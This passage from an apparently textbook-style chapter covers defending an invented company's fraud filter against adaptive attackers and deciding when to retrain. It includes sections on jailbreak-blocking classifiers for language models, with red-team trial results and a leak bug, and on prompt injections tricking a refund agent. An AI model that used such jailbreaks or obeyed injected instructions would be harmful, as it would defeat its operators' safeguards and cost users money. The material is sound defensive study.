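The expectation usually has no exact formula, so the attacker samples predictions from the model and uses them to estimate which small change would bring the average closer to the target. The attacker makes that change and repeats the process, staying within the limit as in projected gradient descent. In another version of the attack, the attacker tries to reproduce an entire target distribution, including its spread.

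For a model of Californian house prices, the target was twice the average price. A change of size 0.2 closed 84% of the gap between the predictions and the target, and a change of size 0.5 closed nearly all of it. For a model of the heating needs of buildings, a change of size 0.5 closed only about 41% of the gap.

Attacks on uncertainty matter more to a company that relies on human reviewers. Arce and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of letters. The network was confident about most digits and unsure about most letters, so its uncertainty was a useful warning of unfamiliar input. Changes of size 0.5 to the pictures nearly removed this difference. Making the network unsure about digits was easier than making it confident about letters. If fraud filters behave the same way, fraudsters would find it easier to overload reviewers with ordinary payments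 that look doubtful than to make a strange payment look routine.

Most of these attacks assume full knowledge of the model, but partial knowledge was often enough. In a test on wine ratings, attackers who did not know the network's design did almost as well as those who did. Attackers who knew only the seven most informative of the 11 features missed a target of 3 by 0.43 on average, compared with 1.36 for those who knew only the seven least informative. The company should therefore protect its most informative features most and prefer features that thieves cannot alter, such as the account's age.

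None of these models included a model of the attacker, so the results don't show how well inference about the original inputs would withstand the same attacks.

### Access and rate limits

Before a payment reaches the filter, the company can limit who may send one and how often. It can verify the identity of everyone who opens an account, keep the filter's scores secret, and cap the number of payments to new recipients.

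Suppose a fraudster needs 1,000 test payments to learn how the filter works, and the company allows each account five payments to new recipients per day. One account would need 200 days, but a ring with 30 accounts would need about a week. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on identity checks that make extra accounts hard to get. The limit also doesn't stop a fraudster whose first disguised payment gets past the filter.

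The false alarms come from honest customers with unusual needs, such as someone who moves house and pays eight tradespeople on one day. Three of those payments would have to wait until the next day or until the customer called the company, but everyone else would notice no delay. To choose a limit, the company can use its logs to count how many honest customers would have reached each possible one.

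The company could also vary the filter's threshold slightly at random, so that the same test payment doesn't always get the same result. Attackers can still reconstruct a randomised rule from enough queries, but only imperfectly. However, the filter would then hold some honest payments that a fixed threshold would have let through.

### Monitoring sequences of payments

Test payments often look harmless one at a time, so the company has to look for patterns. One rule might raise an alert when an account makes three payments of under $5 to new recipients within a day. Small test payments came before 40 of the 60 known thefts, so this rule could give warning of at most two-thirds of them.

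Suppose the company has 200,000 accounts and that 0.1% of honest customers match the pattern during the year. That makes 200 false alerts against 40 real ones, so only one alert in six involves a theft. Closing an account on that evidence would be unfair, but asking the customer to confirm the next large payment would be reasonable.

The rule can't raise an alert before the third test payment. An alert after the second would come sooner and catch thieves who test only twice, but more honest customers would trigger it. Thieves can also spread their tests across accounts, so the company should count payments by device and recipient as well. Counting by device would produce false alerts when many people share a computer, as in a library.

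### Filters on inputs and outputs

Operators of language models use filters similar to the invented payment filter to screen the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

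*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first generation worked. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It allowed explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote thousands of examples of both, and software translated, rephrased and disguised them. The researchers then trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The second scores an answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop it midway, so users don't have to wait for the filter to check a complete answer.

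The researchers tested two versions, but neither was shown to both withstand human attackers and refuse few ordinary requests. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, built to block questions about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

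A separate test measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the human trial. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the classifier for prompts reduced this to 2%, and adding the one for answers reduced it to 0.5%.

The human trial also uncovered a software error that could let up to 128 tokens of an answer reach the user after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this, so operators should test the complete system.

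### The second generation of classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. This "exchange classifier" was harder to defeat but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they screened exchanges with a cheaper classifier first and sent only the flagged ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first screening because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

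The final version uses a linear probe for the first stage. A language model computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. To keep one odd word from causing a refusal, the researchers average the probe's results over neighbouring tokens.

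The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combined both classifiers, weighting the probe 0.55 and the separate model 0.45. In tests, the combination did better than either classifier alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. Combining two separate models, whose mistakes were more similar, helped less.

The table compares the systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

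| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of its classifier system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

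The gain in security is less certain. The new system had one weakness in 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than the other system's 13 in 695,000, but if the two were equally vulnerable, a result this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, and the questions and prizes changed between some of the trials. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate models, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

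How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation, which would make the drop only about a third. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so the wrongful refusal rate may be lower. At 0.05%, a million exchanges would include 500 refusals. These probably affect mostly people with legitimate scientific questions, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

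These filters would work better with the monitoring described earlier. Testers of the final version made about 114 attempts an hour, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, or more than 3,000 attempts at the average pace. An operator that reviewed accounts after repeated refusals would have had many chances to stop an attacker before they found the weakness.

The payment company could copy the two-stage design. A fast rule would pick out payments that could be disguised frauds, and the company would run the slow inference about originals only on those. If the rule selected 5.5% of a million payments a year, the company would have to run the inference on about 150 a day. Any fraud that the fast rule missed would not get the slower, better check, so the company should set the rule to select too many payments rather than too few.

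### Human review

Human reviewers can use evidence that the filter doesn't have. For instance, they can phone the customer or notice that a shop's address is an empty building. Review can therefore stop new kinds of fraud, but only if the payment reaches a reviewer.

Suppose the company holds 10,000 of its million payments for review, and 100 of them are fraudulent. If reviewers catch 90% of the frauds and wrongly reject 2% of the honest payments, they stop 90 frauds and block 198 honest payments. Most rejected payments are honest because honest payments outnumber frauds 99 to one among those held. The company should therefore let customers appeal and should not treat every rejected payment as a proven fraud when it trains the next filter.

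The delay can be hours normally and much longer during an attack. If 27 held payments arrive each day and the staff can review 30, a flood of 300 suspicious payments would add ten days to the wait. With spare capacity for only three a day, the staff would need 100 days to clear the backlog. Reviewers can limit the damage by starting with the payments that put the most money at risk, but then small legitimate payments wait longest.

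Reviewers of an AI agent's work need to see what the agent did as well as what it told the user, because many successful attacks in the prompt-injection competition left no sign in the agent's final answer.

### Limits on what a model or agent may do

The last safeguard limits the damage from an attack that has got past everything else. Suppose the invented company lets an agent read disputes and pay refunds, and 3% of prompt injections succeed, roughly the rate per attempt in the two competitions. A fraudster who files 1,000 disputes in a day, each containing an injection, would succeed 30 times. At $2,000 per refund, the company would lose $60,000. If the agent could refund no more than $50 at a time, the loss would be $1,500. A limit of $500 a day on the agent's total refunds would cap the day's loss at $500, however many injections succeeded.

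These limits affect honest customers too. Anyone owed more than $50 has to wait for a member of staff. Attackers could also use up the $500 daily limit so that nobody else gets an automatic refund that day. Separate limits for each customer would make this harder, though a ring with many accounts could still do it.

The company should give the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that handles disputes needs to see the disputed payment, but not other customers' records or the filter's settings. It can send refunds only to the account that made the payment, so that an injected instruction can't redirect the money. A fraudster who controls that account could still collect an undeserved refund.

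The fraud filter needs limits as well. If it can hold a payment but not close an account, a mistake delays a payment instead of locking the customer out of their money. The company can also require two employees to approve any change to the score at which the filter holds payments. A fraudster would then have to bribe both, but urgent changes would have to wait until both were available.

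## Deciding when to retrain

The invented company's filter stays the same while honest customers and fraudsters change their habits. After some weeks it misses more fraud and holds more legitimate payments than a newly trained version would. Limits and human review reduce the damage but don't update the filter, so the company has to decide when a new version is worth paying for.

### The cost of waiting

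Retraining makes sense when the loss it should prevent is larger than the total cost of data, computation, checking and deployment. That loss is the staleness cost, meaning the extra loss from keeping an old model in service instead of a retrained one. Suppose the company pays investigators $15,000 to check new reports, and spends $5,000 on computation, $15,000 on testing and $5,000 on deployment, so each retraining costs $40,000. Suppose also that the weekly staleness cost is zero in a new version's first week and rises by $5,000 each week after that.

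If the company retrains every n weeks, its average weekly cost is

c/n + s(n − 1)/2,

where c is the cost of retraining and s is the weekly growth in the loss. The first term spreads the retraining cost over n weeks. The second is the average of the weekly losses 0, s, 2s and so on, up to (n − 1)s.

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining, per week | Staleness, per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
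| 1 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 |
| 3 | $13,333 | $5,000 | $18,333 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $17,500 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| 8 | $5,000 | $17,500 | $22,500 |

The lowest cost is at n = √(2c/s), which here is exactly four weeks.

If checking and deployment take a week, every version is already a week old when it enters service. This adds $5,000 to the weekly cost whatever the retraining interval, so retraining every four weeks is still cheapest, at $22,500 a week.

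Moderate errors in the estimates do little harm. If the loss grew only half as fast, the best interval would be six weeks, but a company that stayed with four would pay only about $800 a week more than necessary. Assuming that the loss keeps growing is riskier. If it levelled off at $15,000 a week, the average weekly cost would be $15,000 + $10,000/n for any interval n of three weeks or longer, and the company would do best never to retrain. To find out whether the loss levels off, the company could have an old version score payments without acting on the scores, and compare its mistakes with those of the current version.

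### Schedules, thresholds and detectors

A four-week schedule is easy to plan but doesn't respond to changes between retrainings. If a new kind of fraud appeared the day after a retraining, an error threshold would start another once the recent error rate passed a set level. A drift detector checks for drift, a difference between the training data and current data that develops over time. It would start a retraining when a statistical test found that the data or the errors had changed. ADWIN, a widely used detector, compares older and newer stretches of recent errors and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. A performance forecast predicts the errors of the old and new versions, so that the company can compare the saving from retraining with its cost.

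*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule, retraining when error crossed a threshold, retraining when the drift detector ADWIN signaled a change, and never retraining, in 3,933 simulated runs. The runs used artificial data, network intrusion records or loan records. Most runs allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the relation between inputs and labels began to change halfway through.

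The choice of trigger mattered much less than whether the model also received a small update after every labelled case. Dasari counted a difference as practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points of accuracy and was large relative to the variation between runs. With small updates, none of 54 comparisons showed such a difference. On the artificial data, a model with small updates and no full retraining reached 77.4% accuracy after the change, and one that was also fully retrained on a schedule reached 77.1%.

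Without small updates, 44 of 54 comparisons showed a practically significant difference. The table gives accuracy after the change on the artificial data.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Schedules beat both triggers when the change was abrupt or gradual. When conditions switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, the triggers did better because they responded soon after each switch, whereas a schedule matched the switches only by luck. The error threshold's 4.1-point lead over the schedule was no longer statistically significant after Dasari corrected for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

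The triggers lost mainly because they used their retrainings badly. With a short deployment delay, the error threshold reacted to random noise and used all its allowed retrainings before the change. Across all the delays, it used 66% to 77% of them too early. Under gradual change, errors rose so slowly that ADWIN used only 30% of its allowed retrainings.

Deployment delay also wasted retrainings, because a new one could not start until the previous one had finished. With 20 retrainings allowed, the schedule called for one every 500 cases. When training and deployment took 520 cases, every second retraining was skipped, leaving about ten. The same delay raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy under abrupt change from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the policy wasted fewer retrainings early on.

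The payment company would have this problem if retraining took five weeks. On a four-week schedule, it would miss every second date and retrain every eight weeks, at an average cost of $47,500 a week. If it started each retraining as soon as the last one finished, the average would be $43,000 a week.

These results may not carry over to fraud detection. Dasari used a linear classifier, a simple model that adapts well to small updates, and every label arrived immediately. Customers may take weeks to report a fraud, which would delay both small updates and error-based triggers. The changes also didn't depend on the model, so the study didn't test an attacker who adapts to each new version or poisons the updates.

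Dasari tried one set of real payment data, in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, but left it out of the main comparison because changes in its features did not consistently make the model worse. On this data, ADWIN used up its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. The company therefore has good reason to start by retraining on a schedule and to treat alarms as prompts to investigate.

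### Alarms that don't justify retraining

Some alarms go off when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily samples from unchanged census data. The population stability index, a common measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each sample had 50 records. With 200 records, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days.

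Testing many features makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose the company tests the filter's five features every day, and each test has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 4.9% a day, so about 18 days a year would have one. Retraining on each of those days would cost $720,000 a year. Stricter tests would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the smaller real changes.

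Even after a real change in the data, the old model may be as good as a new one. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs, p(x), from a change in how the labels depend on the inputs, p(y | x). For example, large payments become more common in December, but a large payment with given features may be no more likely to be fraudulent than before. In a simulation where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. In another, where the rule behind the labels changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. Keeping the old model is safe only if it already classifies the newly common cases well. A fraud filter trained on few large payments might need retraining when they became common.

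Frequent retraining can also do harm. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested models that were retrained from scratch whenever a detector raised an alarm. This helped when the change was severe. On one kind of data with a mild change, the models made more errors when the detector correctly found the change than when it missed it. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, runs with more false alarms also tended to have more errors. The harm would probably be smaller for a company that retrains on years of records, since these models had at most 1,000 cases to learn from.

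Vaquet and Hinder also point out that errors can rise while the best possible model stays the same, for instance because the labels have become noisier. If customers started confirming held payments carelessly, the hypothetical filter would appear to make more mistakes, and retraining it on those confirmations could make it worse.

### Finding the cause

An alarm might mean that fraudsters have changed their methods, that honest customers have, that the reports are wrong, or that a computer fault has corrupted the filter's inputs. The company could look for these signs:

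| Cause | Likely signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Fraudulent payments change, honest ones don't, and the new frauds exploit weaknesses of the current version | Tighten limits at once; retrain when investigators have confirmed enough cases |
| Ordinary drift | Honest payments change too, perhaps with the season or a new product | Keep the filter if it is still accurate; otherwise retrain |
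| Bad labels | Payments look normal, but customers' reports disagree with investigators' checks | Correct or remove the reports before training |
| Broken data feed | Values go missing or stop varying, often just after a software update | Repair the feed and leave the filter alone |

This section takes its signs of an attack mostly from *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018). Because attackers adapt to the model in service, the company can test for an attack by running new frauds through an earlier version of the filter. If the earlier version catches most of them, fraudsters have probably adapted to the current one. The test works only on frauds the company knows about. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) also warns that attackers can inject data to raise a false alarm.

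A broken data feed can closely resemble a change in behaviour. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because the software fails to match users with their records and fills the gaps with zeros. Only people who actually listen less are more likely to leave.

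Leest and colleagues then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many departures it catches with how many of its warnings are right. When behaviour had changed, an estimate that assumed a change in behaviour was off by 0.01 on average, and one that assumed a recording fault was off by 0.41. When the matching had failed, the first estimate was off by 0.16 on average and the second by 0.05. Statistics on the filter's inputs may not reveal which explanation is right, so the company needs to inspect the feed itself.

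*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) works through such an investigation. In one week, a company sends 22% more offers to subscribers who seem likely to leave, and nobody in marketing can explain why. Labels for departures arrive a month late, so the team can't measure the model's accuracy. The team finds that recorded activity has dropped, rules out outside causes, and traces the activity data back to a table of user sessions. Data saved before a recent software update give normal results, so the update was the cause. Retraining the model four days before the alert had not solved the problem.

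Late labels also slow the diagnosis of fraud. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, the system took exactly 1,000 cases longer to detect a change in p(y | x), though it detected changes in the inputs as quickly as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes watching for disagreement between several models, which requires no new labels. The company could also extend its random checks of confirmations to all recent payments.

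### Checks before and after retraining

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, turn this caution into a procedure. Their system retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. Separate checks on the feed look for missing values, values that have stopped changing, and averages far outside their normal range. They need no labels, so they can find a fault before anyone knows whether the predictions were right.

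A retrained model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old one stays ready to take over if the new one does worse or the feed turns out to be corrupt. The payment company could do the same, but it would have to wait for customers' reports at both stages, which would lengthen the deployment delay.

This caution is useful only when retraining is burdensome. Sadeghian and colleagues compared policies on 13 data streams, counting each retraining as equivalent to a set number of prediction errors. When a retraining counted as no more than one error, policies that retrained frequently did best, and removing the staged introduction improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. When it counted as 200 errors, the full procedure had the second-best average rank of six policies, behind a simpler one that retrained at every alarm but kept the staged introduction. None of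 the differences in rank at 200 errors was statistically significant.

### Staleness near the cases that matter

Error rates and drift tests usually cover all the labelled data, but a model may be used on only some kinds of case. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a firm that predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, the model's average error rises, but retraining would hardly help those customers.

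Their method, CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm), therefore gives more weight to errors on cases similar to the new ones. For a new case q, recent labelled data D and a model M, the expected loss is

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) · Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(M, x, y).

The sum runs over all |D| labelled cases in D. The similarity sim(q, x) is close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the invented filter has three recent reports to compare with a new payment. It missed two frauds, whose similarities to the new payment are 0.9 and 0.1, and judged the third payment correctly. Then ψ = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33.

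CARA estimates the staleness cost by adding up ψ for all the new cases and subtracting the same total calculated with the model's training data. The subtraction prevents pointless retraining when new cases have moved into a region that was always hard to judge. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same units, for instance by deciding that five seconds of training count as much as 150 wrong answers.

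CARA has three versions. The first retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at regular intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have cost least on past data.

On records of Australian electricity prices, the threshold version of CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for ADWIN. Its total cost was 8% above the lowest possible, and ADWIN's was 286% above. But that total includes CARA's own estimate of staleness, which favours CARA. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report that CARA was more accurate than the detectors when the retraining cost was low. Averaged over all the retraining costs they tried, it was less accurate than ADWIN on the electricity data (68% against 72%), a loss that a company might accept if its retraining costs are high.

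CARA can also overestimate staleness when the problem itself gets harder. If fraudulent and honest payments became harder to tell apart, errors would rise near the new payments, and the estimated staleness cost would rise too, even if a retrained model made just as many errors.

### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

To avoid this mistake, the company has to estimate how well a new version would do before paying for it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, start from the total cost over T periods:

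C = eN · (αR + Σ_t error(m_t, t)), with α = c/(eN).

Here R is the number of retrainings, m_t is the model in service in period t, and error(m_t, t) is its error rate in that period. A retraining costs c, a mistake costs e, and the model makes N predictions per period. The ratio α is the reduction in the error rate that would recover the cost of a retraining within one period.

Suppose a mistake costs the payment company $100 on average and the filter screens 20,000 payments a week. Then α = 40,000/(100 × 20,000) = 0.02. Retraining pays for itself if it cuts the error rate by two percentage points for one week, or by a quarter of a point for eight weeks.

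An average cost per mistake can mislead when a missed fraud costs thousands of times as much as a wrongly held payment. The choice of measure also affects how often a system retrains. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, V and Ji (2026) trained a system to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The system made 169 updates on average when they rewarded it for overall accuracy, but eight when they rewarded it for the F1 score on delayed flights, which also produced a higher F1 score. All the policies they compared performed close to guessing on a measure that gives delayed and punctual flights equal weight, so the study is weak evidence about which policy is best.

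Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of retrainings in the best plan, R*. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. Then

R* ≤ T − √(α/L).

In the four-week example, each week the model ages adds $5,000 to the weekly loss, or 0.25 percentage points of error, so L = 0.0025 and √(α/L) is about 2.8. If the company plans to replace the whole system in three weeks, the limit is below one, so it should not retrain. Over 12 weeks the limit is nine retrainings, although the best plan has only two, so the formula is more useful for ruling out retraining than for choosing a schedule. In one of Regol and colleagues' artificial datasets, the best plan included no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but the formula ruled it out only above 0.96.

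The formula can fail when retraining costs very little. With one period left, α = 0.09 and L = 0.10, retraining would cost 0.09 and could save 0.10, but the formula rules it out. The formula is safe to use when α is at least four times L, as it is in the company's case.

To choose the moment, Regol and colleagues forecast the error rates of future models with a method they call UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster):

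1. Test each past model on the data from later periods.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the period in which a model was trained, the period in which it is used, the gap between them, and how far the average inputs have moved recently.
3. Use the regression to predict the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, with a probability distribution around each prediction.
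4. Add up the possible costs of retraining now and of waiting, including the retrainings that would follow later. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower that way.
5. Add the new results after each period and fit the regression again.

The regression needs only the dates and the recent movement of the inputs, so it can predict the error of a model that hasn't been trained. Step 4 compares unfavourable outcomes instead of average ones because a forecast based on so few past models could easily be wrong.

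Regol and colleagues tested UPF on electricity prices, flight delays, restaurant and hotel reviews, game reviews, wildlife photographs and two artificial datasets. Each test had seven periods of history and eight periods in which the methods decided whether to retrain. They compared UPF with three drift detectors, each at two settings, and all three versions of CARA. Over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's threshold version was slightly better on flight delays. Some of UPF's leads were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on the restaurant and hotel reviews.

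The table shows results for electricity prices when retraining was cheap (α = 0.1).

| Method | Retrainings | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold version | 0.33 | 66% | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, stricter setting | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
| Best plan in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |

UPF did better than the others but still retrained less than half as often as it should have. When the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9), it almost never retrained, and its cost of 2.69 was close to the lowest possible, 2.68. On the game reviews, when the retraining cost was low, it retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times, and did worse than methods that retrained more often.

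The company would not need a precise value of α. When Regol and colleagues tested UPF on the game reviews, its total cost rose by more than 1% only when the value they gave it was badly wrong. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it.

UPF needs past versions of the filter that aged in much the same way as the next one will. The company could begin with the four-week schedule, keep every old version, and start using the forecast once it had about seven. If fraudsters then learned to probe each new version faster, the filter would age sooner than forecast.

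## Retraining against attackers who adapt

The four-week schedule assumes that the cost of keeping an old filter grows by $5,000 a week whatever the company does. That assumption may be reasonable for changes in honest customers' habits, but fraudsters respond to the version of the filter in use, so each retraining changes what they do next.

### How an attacker differs from ordinary drift

Honest customers shop the same way whichever version of a fraud detector is in use, but thieves adapt to it. Suppose thieves have been splitting large transfers into payments of $300. The company retrains the detector on these thefts, and the thieves switch to payments of $150, which still get through. The training data showed how thieves behaved towards the old version, and releasing the new one gave them a reason to change.

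*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) points out that making a classifier hard to evade can also make it hard to repair. A very strict filter passes only payments that closely resemble honest ones, so thieves who get past it have learned to imitate honest payments, and retraining can't separate thefts from honest payments that look the same. A looser filter with fewer features is easier to evade but reveals less to attackers. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding from attackers which features matter. For example, the invented company could leave the age of the recipient's account out of the filter and use it only to search for fraud among payments that have already passed. More thefts would succeed at first, but the company would find them sooner and could retrain the filter on them.

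Many attacks can still succeed after repeated retraining. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested a network-traffic classifier and an attacker that both retrained over four rounds, under conditions that favoured the attacker. In this test, 43.5% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 17.8% for the best earlier attack method.

### Retraining on the attacker's best replies

A company can play out part of this contest on its own computers before it releases anything. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a procedure called RAD that works with any learning algorithm:

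1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, compute the alteration that would serve the attacker best against this classifier.
3. Add every altered example that is not already in the data, with the label "malicious".
4. Train again on everything, and repeat until step 2 produces nothing new.

Suppose a filter holds every payment above a threshold, and training sets the threshold halfway between the largest honest payment and the smallest fraudulent one. Honest payments go up to $200, the one known fraud was for $1,000, and thieves don't bother with less than $300. The first threshold is $600, so a thief's best response is a payment just under $600. Retraining with that example lowers the threshold to about $400, and the best response becomes a payment just under $400. Retraining again lowers the threshold to about $300. A payment small enough to pass is then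 no longer worth the trouble, so the loop stops.

A company that stopped after one round of adversarial training would have released the filter with the $400 threshold, and thieves would have sent payments of $399. In real data, legitimate and fraudulent payments overlap, so each time the company lowered the threshold, the filter would also hold some honest customers' payments.

For step 2, Li and colleagues mostly use an attacker who minimises f(x) + c(x, x₀), where f(x) is the classifier's score for the altered example x, and c(x, x₀) is the penalty for changing the original x₀ into x. A negative score means "honest". If the classifier would still catch the altered example, the attacker leaves the original unchanged. The procedure can also use other attacker models, including ones learned from people's behaviour.

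### What the bound guarantees

Let a(x, β) be the attacker's best alteration of x against a classifier with parameters β, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. The adversarial risk is

A(β) = Σ_honest ℓ(x, y; β) + Σ_malicious ℓ(a(x, β), y; β) + penalty(β),

where the penalty discourages extreme parameters. Minimising this directly is hard, because the alterations change whenever β does. Let T(β) be the ordinary training loss, with the same penalty, on all the original and added examples in the last round. Li and colleagues prove that

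min A(β) ≤ T(β).

The bound holds because the loop stops only when the training data already contain every best alteration against the final classifier. The final training loss therefore includes every term of that classifier's adversarial risk, plus nonnegative terms for the original frauds and for alterations from earlier rounds. This means that the final classifier's adversarial risk is at most its training loss, and so is the lowest possible adversarial risk. The result about the final classifier is more useful to a company than the bound on the lowest possible risk, because the company is about to release that classifier.

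The guarantee has several conditions. The loop must finish, which is certain only if the number of possible alterations is finite. In the experiments, it finished in 5 to 20 rounds. The company must keep every added example at full weight, even if malicious examples outnumber honest ones. Step 2 must find the attacker's best alteration, and no other alteration can be equally good. The bound covers only the training examples and the kind of attacker in step 2, so it doesn't limit losses from new thefts or from a disguise the company left out. It can also be loose, because a fraud with ten stored disguises counts 11 times in T but once in A.

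Finding the best alteration is often too hard to do exactly. Li and colleagues therefore have the computer improve one randomly chosen feature at a time, restart from several random points and keep the best result. If there are B malicious examples and the search misses the best alteration with probability q, the bound on the number of mistakes holds with probability 1 − p once the defender adds

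δ = Bq + [√((ln p)² − 8Bq ln p) − ln p] / 2.

With the invented company's 60 thefts, a 1% chance of missing the best disguise and 95% confidence, δ is about 4.5, so the company would have to allow for four or five more missed thefts than its training loss suggests.

### Tests on spam and digits

Li and colleagues first compared RAD with an earlier algorithm that minimises adversarial risk directly but can't handle more than about 30 features. On emails from the energy company Enron, described by 30 words, RAD did nearly as well and ran much faster. They then tested logistic regression, a support vector machine (another standard classifier) and a neural network, with and without retraining, on 2,000 word features and separately on the MNIST digits. When alterations carried little penalty for the attacker, the classifiers without retraining did much worse, while the retrained ones hardly changed.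 On data without attacks, retraining never made a classifier significantly worse.

In most of these tests, the attacker used the same method as the simulated attacker in training. In a supplementary test, the real attacker had a different cost function from the one the defender had assumed, and retraining still worked. In another test, the defender trained against a model of how people had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, then faced the emails those people had written. The retrained filter caught more of them. The people were also much less successful than the computed attacks, so a company that trains only against computed attacks may be preparing for stronger opponents than it has. But the test used recorded attempts, so those people could not adapt to the retrained filter.

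### Rapid response to newly seen attacks

RAD needs a model of the attacker in advance. Developers of language models also retrain after they see a new attack, because they don't expect to foresee every attack. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that developers can't solve prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

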